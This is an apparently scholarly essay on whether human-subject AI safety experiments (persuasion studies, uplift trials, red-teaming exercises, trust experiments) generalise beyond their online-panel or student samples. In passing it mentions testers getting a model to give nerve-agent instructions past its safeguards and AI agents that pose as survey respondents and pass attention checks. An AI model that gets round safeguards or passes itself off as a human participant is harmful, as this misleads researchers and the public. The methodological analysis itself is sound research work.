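# External validity of human-subject experiments in AI safety research

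## The experiments and what it takes to generalise from them

AI safety researchers run experiments on people to learn how far an AI system can change someone's mind, how much it would help a person trying to build a weapon, what a determined tester can make it do, and whether its users notice when it is wrong. The participants are mostly people whom researchers can reach easily: students, hired professionals, and members of online panels, who have signed up with a company such as Prolific or Mechanical Turk to do studies or small tasks for pay. The conclusions are usually about other people, such as the general public, doctors at work or would-be attackers. These experiments are a poor guide to decisions about AI unless they have some external validity, which is how far a causal effect found in one study holds for other people, settings, treatments, outcomes or times.

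### Four kinds of experiment

The work falls roughly into four kinds.

- In a persuasion study, participants give an opinion, read a message from an AI system or talk with it, and give the opinion again; developers and regulators use the size of the change to judge whether a model could sway the public.
- In an uplift trial, some participants attempt a task with an AI system while others attempt it without one or with a different one, and the gap between them helps a developer decide whether a model is safe to release and with what safeguards.
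- In a red-teaming exercise, participants try to make an AI system behave harmfully, so that its developer can find the faults and decide whether they need fixing before release.
- In a trust experiment, participants make decisions with the help of AI advice that is sometimes wrong, and the rate at which they follow the wrong advice (over-reliance) bears on whether a human check can count as a safeguard.

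Uplift trials have the most developed literature on method. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 such studies. Seven of the studies tested whether an AI system could help a threat actor, meaning a person or group that would try to use it to cause serious harm. The rest covered more ordinary work, including some in medicine and software engineering. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), some organisations count any gain in human performance as uplift, while the UK AI Safety Institute has used the word only for help that bad actors might get with harmful tasks.

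Unlike the other experiments, red-teaming exercises more often produce a list of faults than an estimate of an effect's size. Many have no comparison group, and Paskov and colleagues point out that they often lack the structure needed for a reliable causal estimate.

Part of this research goes back to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), in which Irving and Askell argued that training AI systems to do what people want depends on facts about human reasoning and bias that only experiments on people can settle. Their main example was debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. AI systems in 2019 could not hold such a debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell suggested that people play all three parts.

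Irving and Askell had already tried debate informally with people. Two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge could not see, and one told the truth about it while the other lied. The honest debater won most of the time, but Irving and Askell did not trust the result, because a judge could expose the liar by giving both debaters 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as they could. People find it hard to lie fluently at speed, but an AI debater might not. In another attempt, experts debated a question in theoretical computer science, and a layperson sided with the liar after misunderstanding the question. Irving and Askell also asked two questions about external validity: whether an untrained person picked at random would judge well enough, and whether people who judge well on one subject also judge well on others.

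### What random assignment settles

*Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002) defines an effect as the difference between what happened to people who received a treatment and what would have happened to the same people without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so researchers usually assign the treatment at random. In AI safety experiments, the treatment is usually access to an AI system or a message from one. Random assignment makes the treated and untreated groups alike on average in everything else, including traits nobody thought to measure, so the difference between their average outcomes estimates the average effect among the participants.

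A message that moves everyone by 5 points has the same average effect as one that moves one person in ten by 50 points and has no effect on the rest. The difference doesn't matter for conclusions about the participants, but it does when someone applies the average to a group with a different mix of people.

Internal validity is the degree to which the treatment caused the difference observed in the study. An uplift trial loses some internal validity if members of the control group secretly use a chatbot at home, or if the developer updates the model halfway through, so that early and late participants use different systems. List (2020), in *Non est Disputandum de Generalizability*, reports the common view that internal validity has to come first, since an estimate that is wrong for the study's own participants gives no basis for conclusions about other people.

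Random assignment is easy to confuse with random selection, which means drawing participants by chance from the target population (the people a study's conclusion is meant to cover). Random assignment makes the two groups in a study comparable with each other, but it doesn't make them resemble people outside the study. A researcher could do both, but Shadish and colleagues call the combination rare because of its cost and the control it requires. Most experimenters use a convenience sample, chosen because its members are easy to reach. Random selection of treatments is even rarer because it requires a full list of them, and no such list exists in a field where new treatments keep appearing. Shadish and colleagues gave AIDS medicine as their example, but AI models seem at least as hard to list.

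Construct validity is the degree to which the things a researcher did and measured stand for the things named in the conclusion. Suppose a study finds that biology students score higher on a written quiz when they have access to a model. That finding may be accurate, but concluding that the model makes novices better able to build a biological weapon requires two further assumptions. The first, that a quiz score stands for practical ability, is a question of construct validity. The second, that students stand for people with hostile intent, is mostly a question of external validity. The two problems tend to occur together in practice. For example, one cybersecurity practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues worried about whether the test environments given to "proxy attackers" were realistic enough.

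### What can differ between the study and the world

Shadish and colleagues describe most experiments as highly local. Each uses the people who were available, usually in one place, with one version of the treatment and a few measures. They say a study can differ from the world in its persons, settings, treatments and outcomes.

All four come up in AI research. Panel members may use chatbots far more than the public does. The setting may be a paid session in which participants have agreed to read whatever the AI system writes, whereas at home they could close the window or never open it. Never opening it is a difference in exposure, which is whether and how often a person encounters the AI behaviour under study in ordinary use. The treatment is typically one model with one set of instructions, while the public uses many models that their makers keep changing. The outcome is often an answer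 on a rating scale a few minutes later, when the real concern is how someone votes or whether they build a working weapon.

Time is a fifth, which Shadish and colleagues sometimes list separately because it can cut across the other four. List also includes it, with the example of Henry Ford's policy of paying above the going wage, which worked on Ford's employees in 1914 but might not work on Ford's employees now. In AI research, the models improve and people get better at using them. The comparison condition changes too, since fewer and fewer people ordinarily work without AI. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that studies often conflate how well people can use AI for a task today with how well they would do if a company released the model and people then spent a few years learning to use it. A trial measures the first, but a decision about release depends largely on the second.

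An effect found in a sound experiment may not carry over to other settings because, as Shadish and colleagues explain, a cause nearly always works together with other conditions, many of them unknown. Their example is Endostatin, a cancer drug that shrank tumours in a Boston laboratory in the 1990s. Other respected researchers could not reproduce the effect, even with the drug shipped from Boston, until they travelled there and learned how to store, handle and inject it. The effect depended on practices that even the drug's discoverers had not fully understood. An AI system that helps people who know how to question it but does little for anyone else would be a similar case.

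Generalising can mean inferring from a narrow group to a broad one, from one narrow group to another, or from a broad group to a narrow one. A persuasion study on a panel usually supports a claim about a whole public. An uplift trial uses results from one small group (recruits) to draw conclusions about another (attackers). A hospital may use a trust experiment on doctors in general to learn about its own staff. Shadish and colleagues treat all of these as one problem, because each requires an inference about whether the effect holds when something changes.

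### The weighting formula

Differences between people are the easiest of the five to put into arithmetic. Suppose the size of an effect depends on a single trait, *g*, that a researcher can measure. Then the average effect in the target population is

effect in target population = Σ over *g* of (share of *g* in the target population) × (effect in *g*)

where Σ means "add up over all the groups". The experiment supplies the effects, and a census or survey supplies the shares.

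In a hypothetical persuasion study, a conversation with a chatbot moves opinion by 12 points among people who use chatbots daily and by 4 points among everyone else. The participants come from an online panel in which 70% of members are daily users, so the average effect in the study is 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 4 = 9.6 points. Only 30% of the public are daily users, so the average effect there is 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 4 = 6.4 points. The study is internally valid and its estimate is correct for the panel, but that estimate is 50% too high for the public.

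The gap of 3.2 points is the difference in the share of daily users (0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4) multiplied by the difference in effects (12 − 4 = 8). The gap would be zero if chatbot use did not change the effect, or if the panel had the same share of daily users as the public. An unrepresentative panel therefore gives a wrong estimate only if a trait that differs between the panel and the population, such as age or time spent online, also changes the effect.

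List notes that adding participants improves an inference about the population they come from, but need not improve one about a different population. With a hundred thousand panel members, the study would report its figure of 9.6 very precisely, but the added precision would not help generalise that figure to other populations.

Knowing the trait helps, but the formula assumes that *g* is the only trait that matters, or more exactly that within each group the people in the study respond, on average, like the people outside it. Suppose daily users on the panel read more carefully than other daily users because they are paid to take part, and the effect among daily users in the public is really 8 points. The true public figure is then 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.2, but the reweighted estimate is still 6.4, and researchers could not detect the error from the study's own data. The statistical corrections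 that researchers apply to real samples handle many traits at once but require the same kind of assumption.

Errors of this size matter less than errors of direction. Shadish and colleagues observe that policymakers will often back a measure that helps some groups more than others, as long as it rarely harms any, and that the conditions that matter most are therefore usually those that reverse an effect. For example, if the conversation moved people who are not daily users 6 points the other way, the formula would give an average effect of +6.6 points in the panel and −0.6 in the public. Debate may be a real case. Irving and Askell suspected that it would work only when judges were above some threshold of ability, and that with weaker judges it would amplify the judges' biases and reward misleading arguments. They called this an intuition, and it might be wrong. If it is right, debate could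 succeed with carefully chosen judges but fail with ordinary ones.

### When a group is missing from the sample

The formula needs an effect estimate for every group in the target population, and an experiment provides none for a group with no participants.

How bad this is depends on how much of the target population is missing. Suppose a tenth of the public never goes online, and so never joins a panel, while the estimate of 6.4 points holds for the rest. If the effect on the offline tenth could plausibly be between −10 and 20 points, the effect on the whole public is between about 4.8 and 7.8 points. That range is wide, but a regulator could still use it.

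Attackers are a much worse case because they are the entire target population. Weighting each participant by their group's share of the target divided by its share of the sample gives the same result as the earlier calculation. In the persuasion example, daily users get a weight of 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43, and the others get 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.33. In an uplift trial about attackers, the attackers' share of the target is 1 and their share of the sample is 0, so their weight is undefined because it requires dividing by zero.

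Researchers therefore recruit proxy participants, people who stand in for a group that nobody can recruit. In the formula, they replace the trait "attacker" with traits that attackers and recruits might share, such as scientific training, hacking experience or free time. This works if an attacker would gain as much from the AI system as a recruit with the same training and time. Researchers cannot test this in the trial because no attackers take part.

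The same problem arises with any other dimension on which a study includes only one value. A trial in which everyone used the same model provides no estimate of the effect for that model's successor, and a study in one country provides none for another. Adding more participants of the same kind would not provide these estimates either.

When there is nothing to weight, researchers have to rely on judgement. Shadish and colleagues describe how scientists do this in practice: they compare the surface features of the study and the target, rule out differences that should not matter, look for ones that should, extend trends in the data, and work out how the effect comes about. They warn that extending a trend beyond the range of the sample is much harder than filling in values within it. For attackers, working out how the effect comes about probably matters most. If an AI system helps recruits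 mainly by sparing them a dull search through published papers, an attacker who was willing to do the search anyway would gain less than the trial suggests. If it helps by spotting mistakes that users could not have found alone, determination would do little to replace that help, and the attacker may gain as much as the recruits or more. Both explanations can fit the same average effect, so a trial that records how participants used the system is more useful here than one that records only whether they succeeded.

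### Experiments that ask whether something can happen

Some experiments don't need a representative sample. The psychologist Douglas Mook argued in *American Psychologist* in 1983 that critics who fault laboratory studies for failing to generalise often misunderstand what the studies are for. An experimenter may want to test what a theory predicts will happen in the laboratory, or to show that something can occur even if it rarely does. Artificial conditions can even strengthen a finding if the effect should have been least likely to appear under them.

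Several safety questions are of this kind. One is whether anyone can get a model to give instructions for making a nerve agent despite its safeguards. A single tester who succeeds has answered the question, whether or not that tester resembles the public. Others are whether an AI system can shift a firmly held belief, or help an untrained person through a particular laboratory step. Because a person might have changed their mind or completed the step anyway, these experiments need a control group, though not a typical one. Mook's point about unfavourable conditions can also apply to trust experiments. If specialists whom the researchers have warned about errors still follow wrong advice, hurried users without the warning are unlikely to do better.

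Other questions are about quantity, such as how many voters a campaign of AI messages would sway, how much releasing a model raises the chance of an attack, and how often nurses accept a wrong dose. Mook's argument does not justify using a convenience sample for these questions, because the answers depend on who the people are and how often the situation comes up.

*On effects that do occur versus effects that can be made to occur* (2023), a partial reply to Mook, gives a reason for care even with the "can it happen" kind of experiment. It accepts that research on both kinds of effect is useful but argues that social psychologists have done too much on effects that can be made to occur and too little on effects that do occur. Its main example is a 2009 finding that people judge food additives with hard-to-pronounce names to be more harmful. A later team reproduced the result with the original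 ten names but found no effect with 50 new names from a standardised procedure. The original experiment had shown that the effect can be made to occur, but under conditions that may be very rare in everyday life.

The objection that an experiment's conditions are unlike ordinary use is weaker for some questions in safety research than for others. If one odd phrasing gets past a model's safeguards, attackers will look for it and share it, so its rarity in ordinary conversation is not very reassuring. Over-reliance is different because usually nobody is trying to cause it. An experiment that produces it only with strange advice on a strange task may provide little evidence about over-reliance on a hospital ward.

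Mook's defence also covers only positive results, because a single success shows that something can be done, while a failure shows only that these participants did not do it in the time they had. If each tester had a one in a thousand chance of breaking a safeguard, a team of 100 would find nothing about 90% of the time, even if the testers were as capable as the people they stand in for. A developer who wants to release a model usually hopes to report a failure of this kind, such as a red team finding no serious fault or participants gaining nothing from the AI system. Such a claim is about everyone who might try, so it depends on who took part far more than a claim of success does.

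## Who takes part

### How an online panel works

People enroll themselves in opt-in online panels, often after seeing an advertisement or an email. Pew Research Center (2026) distinguishes these from panels like its own, which it recruits by picking people at random and contacting them offline. Prolific, the panel used in several of the experiments below, advertises a pool of more than 200,000 people who have passed its identity checks. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) puts Prolific's active membership at about 102,000 in the United States, 53,500 in the United Kingdom and 12,800 in Canada.

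Members fill in a profile with details such as their age, country, first language, education and employment. Researchers use these answers to decide who is eligible, set the pay, and usually admit eligible members first come, first served until the study is full. Much of this screening relies on self-reported information. Many researchers also screen members on their past participation. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022), an experiment on AI advice, admitted only people who reported being US nationals, had completed at least 100 earlier studies, and had an approval rate of at least 95%. The approval rate is the share of a member's past work that researchers accepted and paid for, so members have a reason to appear careful.

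Most researchers add attention checks, which are questions whose answer is obvious or given in the question. In a typical one, participants must pick "somewhat disagree" regardless of their opinion. The advice experiment used two attention checks and excluded anyone who failed either.

Pay varies a lot. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) paid about £12 an hour in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) paid their Prolific participants $16.50 in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. But McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, cites a 2018 finding that the median worker on one popular platform earned $2 an hour.

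Studies fill on a first-come basis, so the sample depends on who is online at the time. When Sehgal and colleagues opened a survey to members in the three countries in July 2026, without quotas, 71% of the 2,500 participants were British, although British members make up about 32% of the three pools combined. The time of day a study opens could cause such an imbalance. Members with fewer than 100 approved submissions were also under-represented, which suggests that regulars claim places faster than newcomers.

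Some members take part in a very large number of studies. In a second part of the same research, the records of 408 members covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, an average of about 1,750 each, or more than one a day. These members all used ChatGPT weekly and had agreed to share their data, so they may be keener than most.

People can also take part more than once within one line of research. The two experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues produced 17,950 responses from 14,779 people. If nobody appears twice within a single experiment, 3,171 people took part in both, which is nearly a third of the second sample. Most of them had already talked with an AI system that was trying to persuade them and been debriefed afterwards. Someone in the general public meeting such a system for the first time would have had neither experience.

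### How panel members differ from the public

Researchers who use panels generally expect the members to be younger, better educated and further to the left than the public. *Hybrid Panels* (2026), a paper on survey methods, gives this warning about its own Prolific sample, but as an expectation rather than a measurement. Participants in Jones and colleagues' Prolific experiment were indeed younger, averaging 36.8 years, while the average American adult is in their late forties.

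The size of the gap depends on the panel. *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples* (Stagnaro, Druckman and colleagues, 2025) compared nine sources with a total of 13,053 participants. Sources that fill demographic quotas came closer to the population, even on attitudes that the quotas did not cover. But people in the quota samples answered less carefully, largely because more of them were on mobile phones. Researchers may therefore have to accept a somewhat less representative sample to get more careful answers.

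Participants' use of AI probably matters more for safety research than their age. In the July 2026 survey, 63% of Prolific members reported using ChatGPT at least weekly. The survey covered only panel members, so it doesn't directly compare them with the public, and weekly use could also be common among other British and American adults by now. To apply the weighting formula to a persuasion or trust experiment, a researcher would need the share of weekly users in both groups, but most demographic quotas leave out AI use.

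Two samples can match on demographics and still differ in their attitudes to AI. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (2024) compared answers to the same survey on AI and morality from a nationally representative American sample and a Prolific sample. The Prolific sample closely matched the census on age and sex, but its answers about AI differed substantially from the national sample's. Weighting by age and sex would have changed little, because those traits already matched. The result shows that a "representative" panel sample is representative only on the traits the company balances, though the two groups would not necessarily respond differently to an experiment.

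### Recruitment in recent studies

The table gives recruitment details for two AI safety projects already mentioned and for *Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026), in which people defended a simulated computer network against an AI attacker.

| Study | Source of participants | Country | Language rule | Sample size | Exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, Study 1 (persuasion) | Prolific | UK | Fluent in English | 8,412 randomised, 8,000 analysed | 339 did not finish, 73 failed an attention check |
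| Hackenburg and colleagues, Study 2 (persuasion) | Prolific | UK | Fluent in English | 10,317 randomised, 9,950 analysed | 301 did not finish, 66 failed an attention check |
| Jones and colleagues, Experiments 1 to 3 (trust) | Psychology undergraduates | US | None stated | 123, 128 and 420 analysed | 17, 16 and 65 for inattention, speed or outside help |
| Jones and colleagues, Experiment 4 (trust) | Prolific | US | English as first language | 401 completed, 386 kept | 15 for inattention, speed or outside help |
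| Aref and colleagues (cyber-defence) | Mechanical Turk workers in software and IT | Australia, India, UK, US | None stated | 83 recruited, 80 analysed | 3 did not finish |

Both persuasion experiments in the table and the last of the four trust experiments recruited English-speaking panel workers. Jones and colleagues used students for the other three trust experiments. They moved to Prolific for the fourth because it paired participants with each other, so many people had to be online at once.

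The cyber-defence study fits less well. Its participants were panel workers, but Aref and colleagues wanted people with relevant jobs and accepted them from India as well as three mainly English-speaking countries. They posted two versions of the game as separate tasks on the same morning and let workers choose between them, whereas most experimenters would have assigned people at random. Differences between the groups could therefore come from differences in who chose each version.

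The claim fits uplift trials worst. A trial of laboratory work needs people who can come to a laboratory, and one such trial in 2025 recruited in the Boston area. Trials in medicine or software engineering need people with the right training, and a general panel has few of them. So the claim is fair for persuasion studies, partly fair for trust studies, and misleading for uplift trials. A percentage for the whole field would require an audit, since a handful of studies is too few to provide one.

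### Audits of sampling in neighbouring fields

Several groups have audited the samples used in related fields, usually to find out how much the research relies on people from "WEIRD" societies (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). None of the audits described here covers AI safety studies specifically.

The audit closest in subject covers FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in AI. In *WEIRD FAccTs*, Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues (2023) manually reviewed 416 papers from 2018 to 2022 and kept the 128 that had data about people from identifiable countries. In 84% of those papers, all the people came from Western countries, and in 63%, all came from the United States.

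Those percentages cover existing datasets as well as people the researchers recruited themselves. When Septiandri and colleagues counted individuals, they counted a dataset again each time a paper used it. A set of 1,000 German credit records appeared in 13 papers and so contributed 13,000 "participants". This is a reasonable way to measure whose data the field depends on, but a poor guide to whom an AI safety team would recruit for an experiment.

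In *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?*, Seaborn, Barbareschi and Chandra (2023) reviewed 749 papers, reporting 827 studies, from the main conference on human-robot interaction between 2006 and 2022. Participants came mostly from WEIRD populations. Reporting of other traits, including age, disability, ideology and expertise in the subject, was limited or unclear. Expertise seems especially relevant to AI safety, where recruits may differ more from professionals or attackers than people in one country differ from people in another.

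The lowest figure comes from ICWSM, a conference on social media research. *WEIRD ICWSM* (Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia, 2024) analysed 420 of 494 papers from 2018 to 2022 and found that 37% relied only on Western data. Most of the people in those papers were social media users whose posts the researchers had collected, not volunteers in experiments. Where a paper gave no country, the auditors assumed that its users were distributed across countries like the platform's users as a whole. The difference from FAccT therefore reflects the kind of data and the counting method, as well as any effort to study more varied people.

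An audit of AI safety research would first have to find out who took part, but AI papers often leave out basic facts about participants. McKee used a language model to search 9,556 papers from two large AI conferences, with spot checks to remove false positives. Of the 304 NeurIPS papers from 2021 and 2022 that involved participants, 54% reported an independent ethics review, 44% reported informed consent and 34% reported pay. Of the 534 such papers at AAAI from 2021 to 2023, 10% reported an ethics review, 3% reported consent and 19% reported pay.

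A missing statement doesn't prove that a researcher skipped the step, and the language model will have made some mistakes. McKee's proposed guidelines are for authors to report where they found participants, how they sampled them, how long the study took, what participants did and how much they were paid. Readers need the recruitment and sampling details before they can use any of the methods for generalizing a result to another population.

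### Inattention, bots and answers written by AI

A panel sample can also mislead because participants' answers do not reflect what they think or can do. Inattention is the oldest such problem, and panel members compare well with students on it. Jones and colleagues applied similar exclusion rules throughout and removed between 11% and 13% of the undergraduates in each of their first three experiments, but under 4% of the Prolific members in the fourth. Panel members have an approval rate to protect and plenty of practice at spotting attention checks.

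However, participants who pass attention checks can still do poor work. For the ICWSM audit, Septiandri and colleagues hired 188 Prolific members with a background in computer science to extract facts from papers. All 188 passed both attention checks, but only 38.2% extracted everything accurately. This was a strict standard, since one wrong field counted as a failure, and the task was harder than a normal questionnaire. Even so, the result matters for trust experiments, because a participant who reads every word but doesn't try hard may accept wrong advice that a professional would question. In the comparison of nine panels, though, two simple checks at the start of a survey substantially improved the answers without making the samples less representative.

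Bots became a bigger worry after *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) described an AI agent that could fill in surveys by itself, giving coherent answers and passing 99.8% of standard attention checks. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that Westwood and others had overstated the danger and conflated several distinct risks. An agent that can complete surveys undetected is a real problem for the future, but its existence doesn't show how many such agents are answering surveys on a panel today.

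Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They detected automated agents in 11–16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in 1% or fewer everywhere else, and most of the agents they detected looked more like old-fashioned bots than language models. Differences between types of platform in the quality of human answers were several times larger than the effect of agents. Direct panels, which recruit their own members, did best. Retraction Watch noted in *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* that two of the study's authors work for Prolific, which is a reason to want independent confirmation.

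*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* gives higher figures. On seven platforms, between 6% and 41% of participants failed tests designed to catch AI agents, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. The two projects used different tests and different sets of platforms, and failing a test is weaker evidence than directly observing an agent answer. Some apparent bots are also people. Leib Litman, whose work appears in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, traced suspicious answers to people in other countries who spoke little English and wanted the money. Studies that restrict participants by country or language can therefore include people who don't meet those requirements.

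Human participants who consult a chatbot are harder to detect. Veselovsky and colleagues (2023) estimated that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers had used a language model for a text-summarising task. Xu and Malkin (2026) point out in *A Penny for Your Prompts* that summarising is unlike most survey research. In summer 2025 they ran a short privacy survey and recorded keystrokes, pasting and switching between browser tabs. Suspected AI use was under 10% on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. Each platform's main group had only about 50 people, and Xu and Malkin could not independently confirm which answers a model had written, but these limitations are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

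Sehgal and colleagues have the most direct evidence on how often participants use AI to answer studies. They matched members' ChatGPT histories to their Prolific records and looked for conversations that supplied answers during a study. They found AI help in 7,100 of the 712,930 submissions, or 1%, with no detectable rise in more than three years. The top 5% of members produced 64% of the assisted submissions.

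The same researchers also surveyed members, and about 11% admitted to ever using AI on a study. To allow for embarrassment, the researchers gave other members a list of statements and asked only how many were true. Some lists included a statement about using AI, and the difference in the average count gave an estimate of 14%. But in the chat histories, 68% of the 408 weekly ChatGPT users had used it on a study at least once. If those people are typical of the 63% of members who use ChatGPT weekly, at least 43% of all members have used AI on a study. Either many members forget or hide their use, or the people who shared their histories are unusually active.

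The 1% figure may be too low for AI safety experiments. Assistance was more common in studies that took longer and paid more, and many persuasion and trust experiments are long for panel studies. The figure also leaves out other chatbots, which three-quarters of the members who shared histories said they used more than once a month. But it could also be too high, because it comes entirely from regular ChatGPT users, who presumably turn to ChatGPT more than other members do.

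The damage from AI-written answers depends on how they relate to the treatment. If a message shifts opinion by 0.40 standard deviations (the usual spread of answers), but a tenth of participants give answers unaffected by it, the measured effect falls to 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.36. This matches one of the simulations Sehgal and colleagues cite, but another produced an inflated effect. If only 1% of participants gave such answers, the dilution would be too small to notice in most experiments. A trust experiment is more exposed if participants check the AI system's advice with another chatbot, because the researcher then measures the judgement of a person using two AI systems.

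Prolific has countermeasures, but they have gaps. In an open letter, its chief executive, Phelim Bradley, listed identity verification, more than 50 checks before members can take part, and a bot detector launched in February 2026 that was 100% accurate in the company's own tests. Prolific also has a detector for AI-written text, but it covers only open-ended questions. Half of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved ratings, multiple choice or other fixed answers. Researchers also rarely penalize AI use. They approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and came from studies whose instructions clearly banned AI.

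Xu and Malkin found no suspected cases among the Prolific members they asked not to use AI, although with 50 people and a low starting rate this could be luck. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk made the quality of the answers worse. Sehgal and colleagues recommend tracking members across many studies instead of judging one response at a time. Removing the top 5% of AI users from their data would have cut the rate of AI-assisted submissions from 1% to 0.4%, but a platform would have to identify those people in advance.

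## Whether online-panel results hold for other people

### The same experiment on two samples

Researchers can check an online panel by running the same experiment on the panel and on a sample that looks more like the public, then comparing the effects. Political scientists made many such comparisons in the 2010s, before anyone was using panels to study chatbots. In 2015, Mullinix, Leeper, Druckman and Freese compared the results of 20 survey experiments run both on Mechanical Turk and on national probability samples, whose members a survey company picks at random from the population. The correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.75.

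Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, then asked why the results matched so well. They compared 27 pairs of experiments with 101,745 responses in total. Most of the original experiments used a panel that the company GfK recruited through random phone numbers and addresses, giving internet access to anyone who lacked it. The replications used the same protocols on Mechanical Turk. Most of the experiments tested how a message or other stimulus changed social and political attitudes, so they are fairly similar to an AI persuasion study.

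There were two possible explanations. The effects might be about the same for everybody, in which case it hardly matters who takes part. Or they might vary a lot between people, but with traits unrelated to joining Mechanical Turk. To find out which, Coppock and colleagues split the participants into 16 groups by age, education, sex, race, ideology and party, and estimated the effect in each group in both versions of each study. The two estimates differed significantly in 59 of the 393 comparisons (15%), and they were never both significant and in opposite directions.

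They then compared groups of people within each study. If older people, for example, really did respond more strongly to a certain message, they should have done so in both the national sample and the Mechanical Turk sample. Usually, the group that responded most strongly in one sample was not the group that did so in the other. The groups' effects were so close to the study's average that their order was largely noise, which favours the first explanation.

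Some of the 59 significant differences are probably real, since chance alone would produce only about 20 in 393 comparisons, although the groups overlap and one unusual study could account for several. Many of the groups were also small, and Coppock and colleagues expect that larger samples would reveal more differences. But they argue that any differences that take such large samples to detect can't be very big.

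The weighting formula shows why a panel's unrepresentative mix of people matters little when groups respond similarly. In the appendix to Snowberg and Yariv's *Testing the Waters*, people aged 55 and over make up 31% of a representative American sample but only 7% of a Mechanical Turk sample. Suppose a message moves younger people by 0.30 SD and older people by 0.20 SD. The average effect is then 0.293 SD on Mechanical Turk and 0.269 SD in the representative sample, a difference of 0.024 SD that most experiments could not detect. If older people didn't respond at all, the averages would be 0.279 SD and 0.207 SD, and the Mechanical Turk estimate would be about a third too high.

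So results from different samples can be expected to match when effects are fairly uniform across people, but they may not match when effects vary. Krupnikov and Levine (2014) compared Mechanical Turk with a YouGov sample using treatments that they expected to work differently on different groups, and the correlation between the estimates was only 0.41. The 27 pairs therefore offer little reassurance to a researcher who has good reason to think that an effect depends on some trait.

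### Students and the difference between levels and effects

Snowberg and Yariv (2021) measured how people behave on things like risk, lying, altruism and competition, and compared the patterns across samples. They didn't test whether a treatment had the same effect in each sample. According to the American Economic Association's *Beyond the lab* (2021), they surveyed about 90% of the roughly 900 undergraduates at Caltech, a couple of hundred students at the University of British Columbia, a sample of 1,000 meant to represent the United States, and workers on Mechanical Turk.

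Correlations between behaviours were similar in all the samples, but the levels of those behaviours differed. The students were more cognitively sophisticated and closer to the economist's ideal of a rational actor. Snowberg gave the example of discounting the future, which students do less than others. That difference doesn't matter if a policy depends only on people discounting the future, but the student figure is wrong for a policy that depends on the rate.

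The same distinction between effects and levels applies in AI safety research. A persuasion study reports an effect, the difference between two groups' average ratings, so a general tendency to give high or low ratings cancels out. An over-reliance rate, such as participants following wrong advice 40% of the time, is a level, so it is biased if participants are more careful or more gullible than the public. A trust experiment that compares two designs of AI assistant is therefore less affected by this bias than one that reports how often people are fooled, even with identical participants.

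Snowberg and Yariv suggest that student behaviour can serve as a bound on behaviour elsewhere. This could work for over-reliance too. If unusually capable students follow bad advice 40% of the time, the public might well do so at least as often. But this requires knowing which way the sample is skewed, which isn't obvious for some AI tasks. Capable students may be better at spotting errors but also more willing to hand a dull task to an AI.

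The non-student samples gave noisier answers. Noise widens the spread of answers, so a shift of the same number of points is smaller when reported in standard deviations. Nearly 100 of the Caltech students also repeated the survey in a laboratory and gave virtually the same answers, which removes one worry about people behaving differently when a researcher is in the room.

### Many samples in many countries

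Both comparisons so far come from North America. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated 28 published psychology findings across 125 samples, with 15,305 people in 36 countries and territories. About half of the samples tested each finding. Fifteen of the 28 findings held up by the usual standard of statistical significance. The median effect was 0.60 SD in the original studies and 0.15 SD in the repeats.

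The results suggest that differences between participants did not cause that drop. If they had, the effects should have been strong at some sites and absent at others. Eleven of the 28 effects varied between sites by more than chance would explain, but for 26 of the 28 the spread was at most 0.1. Whether an effect appeared depended more on which effect it was than on who took part or where. Many of the original estimates were probably too high. The same could easily happen in AI safety research. When a second team fails to find an effect that the first team reported, an inflated first estimate is a more likely explanation than an unusual sample.

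A spread of 0.1 is small compared with an effect of 0.60, but not compared with one of 0.15. If the average effect is 0.15, about one site in 15 would have a true effect in the opposite direction. Small effects are therefore less likely to hold across populations, even when they vary only slightly between populations.

Klein and colleagues also compared WEIRD countries with less WEIRD ones and found little difference. Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024) argue against reading much into this in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*. In the study, 39% of participants were in the United States. The sites were universities or Mechanical Turk, so even the participants in poorer countries tended to be well-off, educated people who were used to computers. The comparison also split countries into only two groups, with Chile in the same group as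 Germany and Sweden but not Uruguay. Finally, about half of the 28 findings could not show cultural variation, because an effect that doesn't exist can't vary between cultures.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues ran simulations and found that a project designed like this one had low power to detect cultural differences. They also reanalysed the data with other measures of culture, which raised the estimates slightly but did not substantially change the conclusions. The project is still good evidence that university students and online workers in many countries respond alike to short psychology experiments, but it is much weaker evidence of how the more than 700 million adults who have never been to school would respond.

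### Other people and other settings

Coppock and colleagues changed only the people and kept the treatment, outcome and setting the same, so even a result that held perfectly in their test could fail outside the survey.

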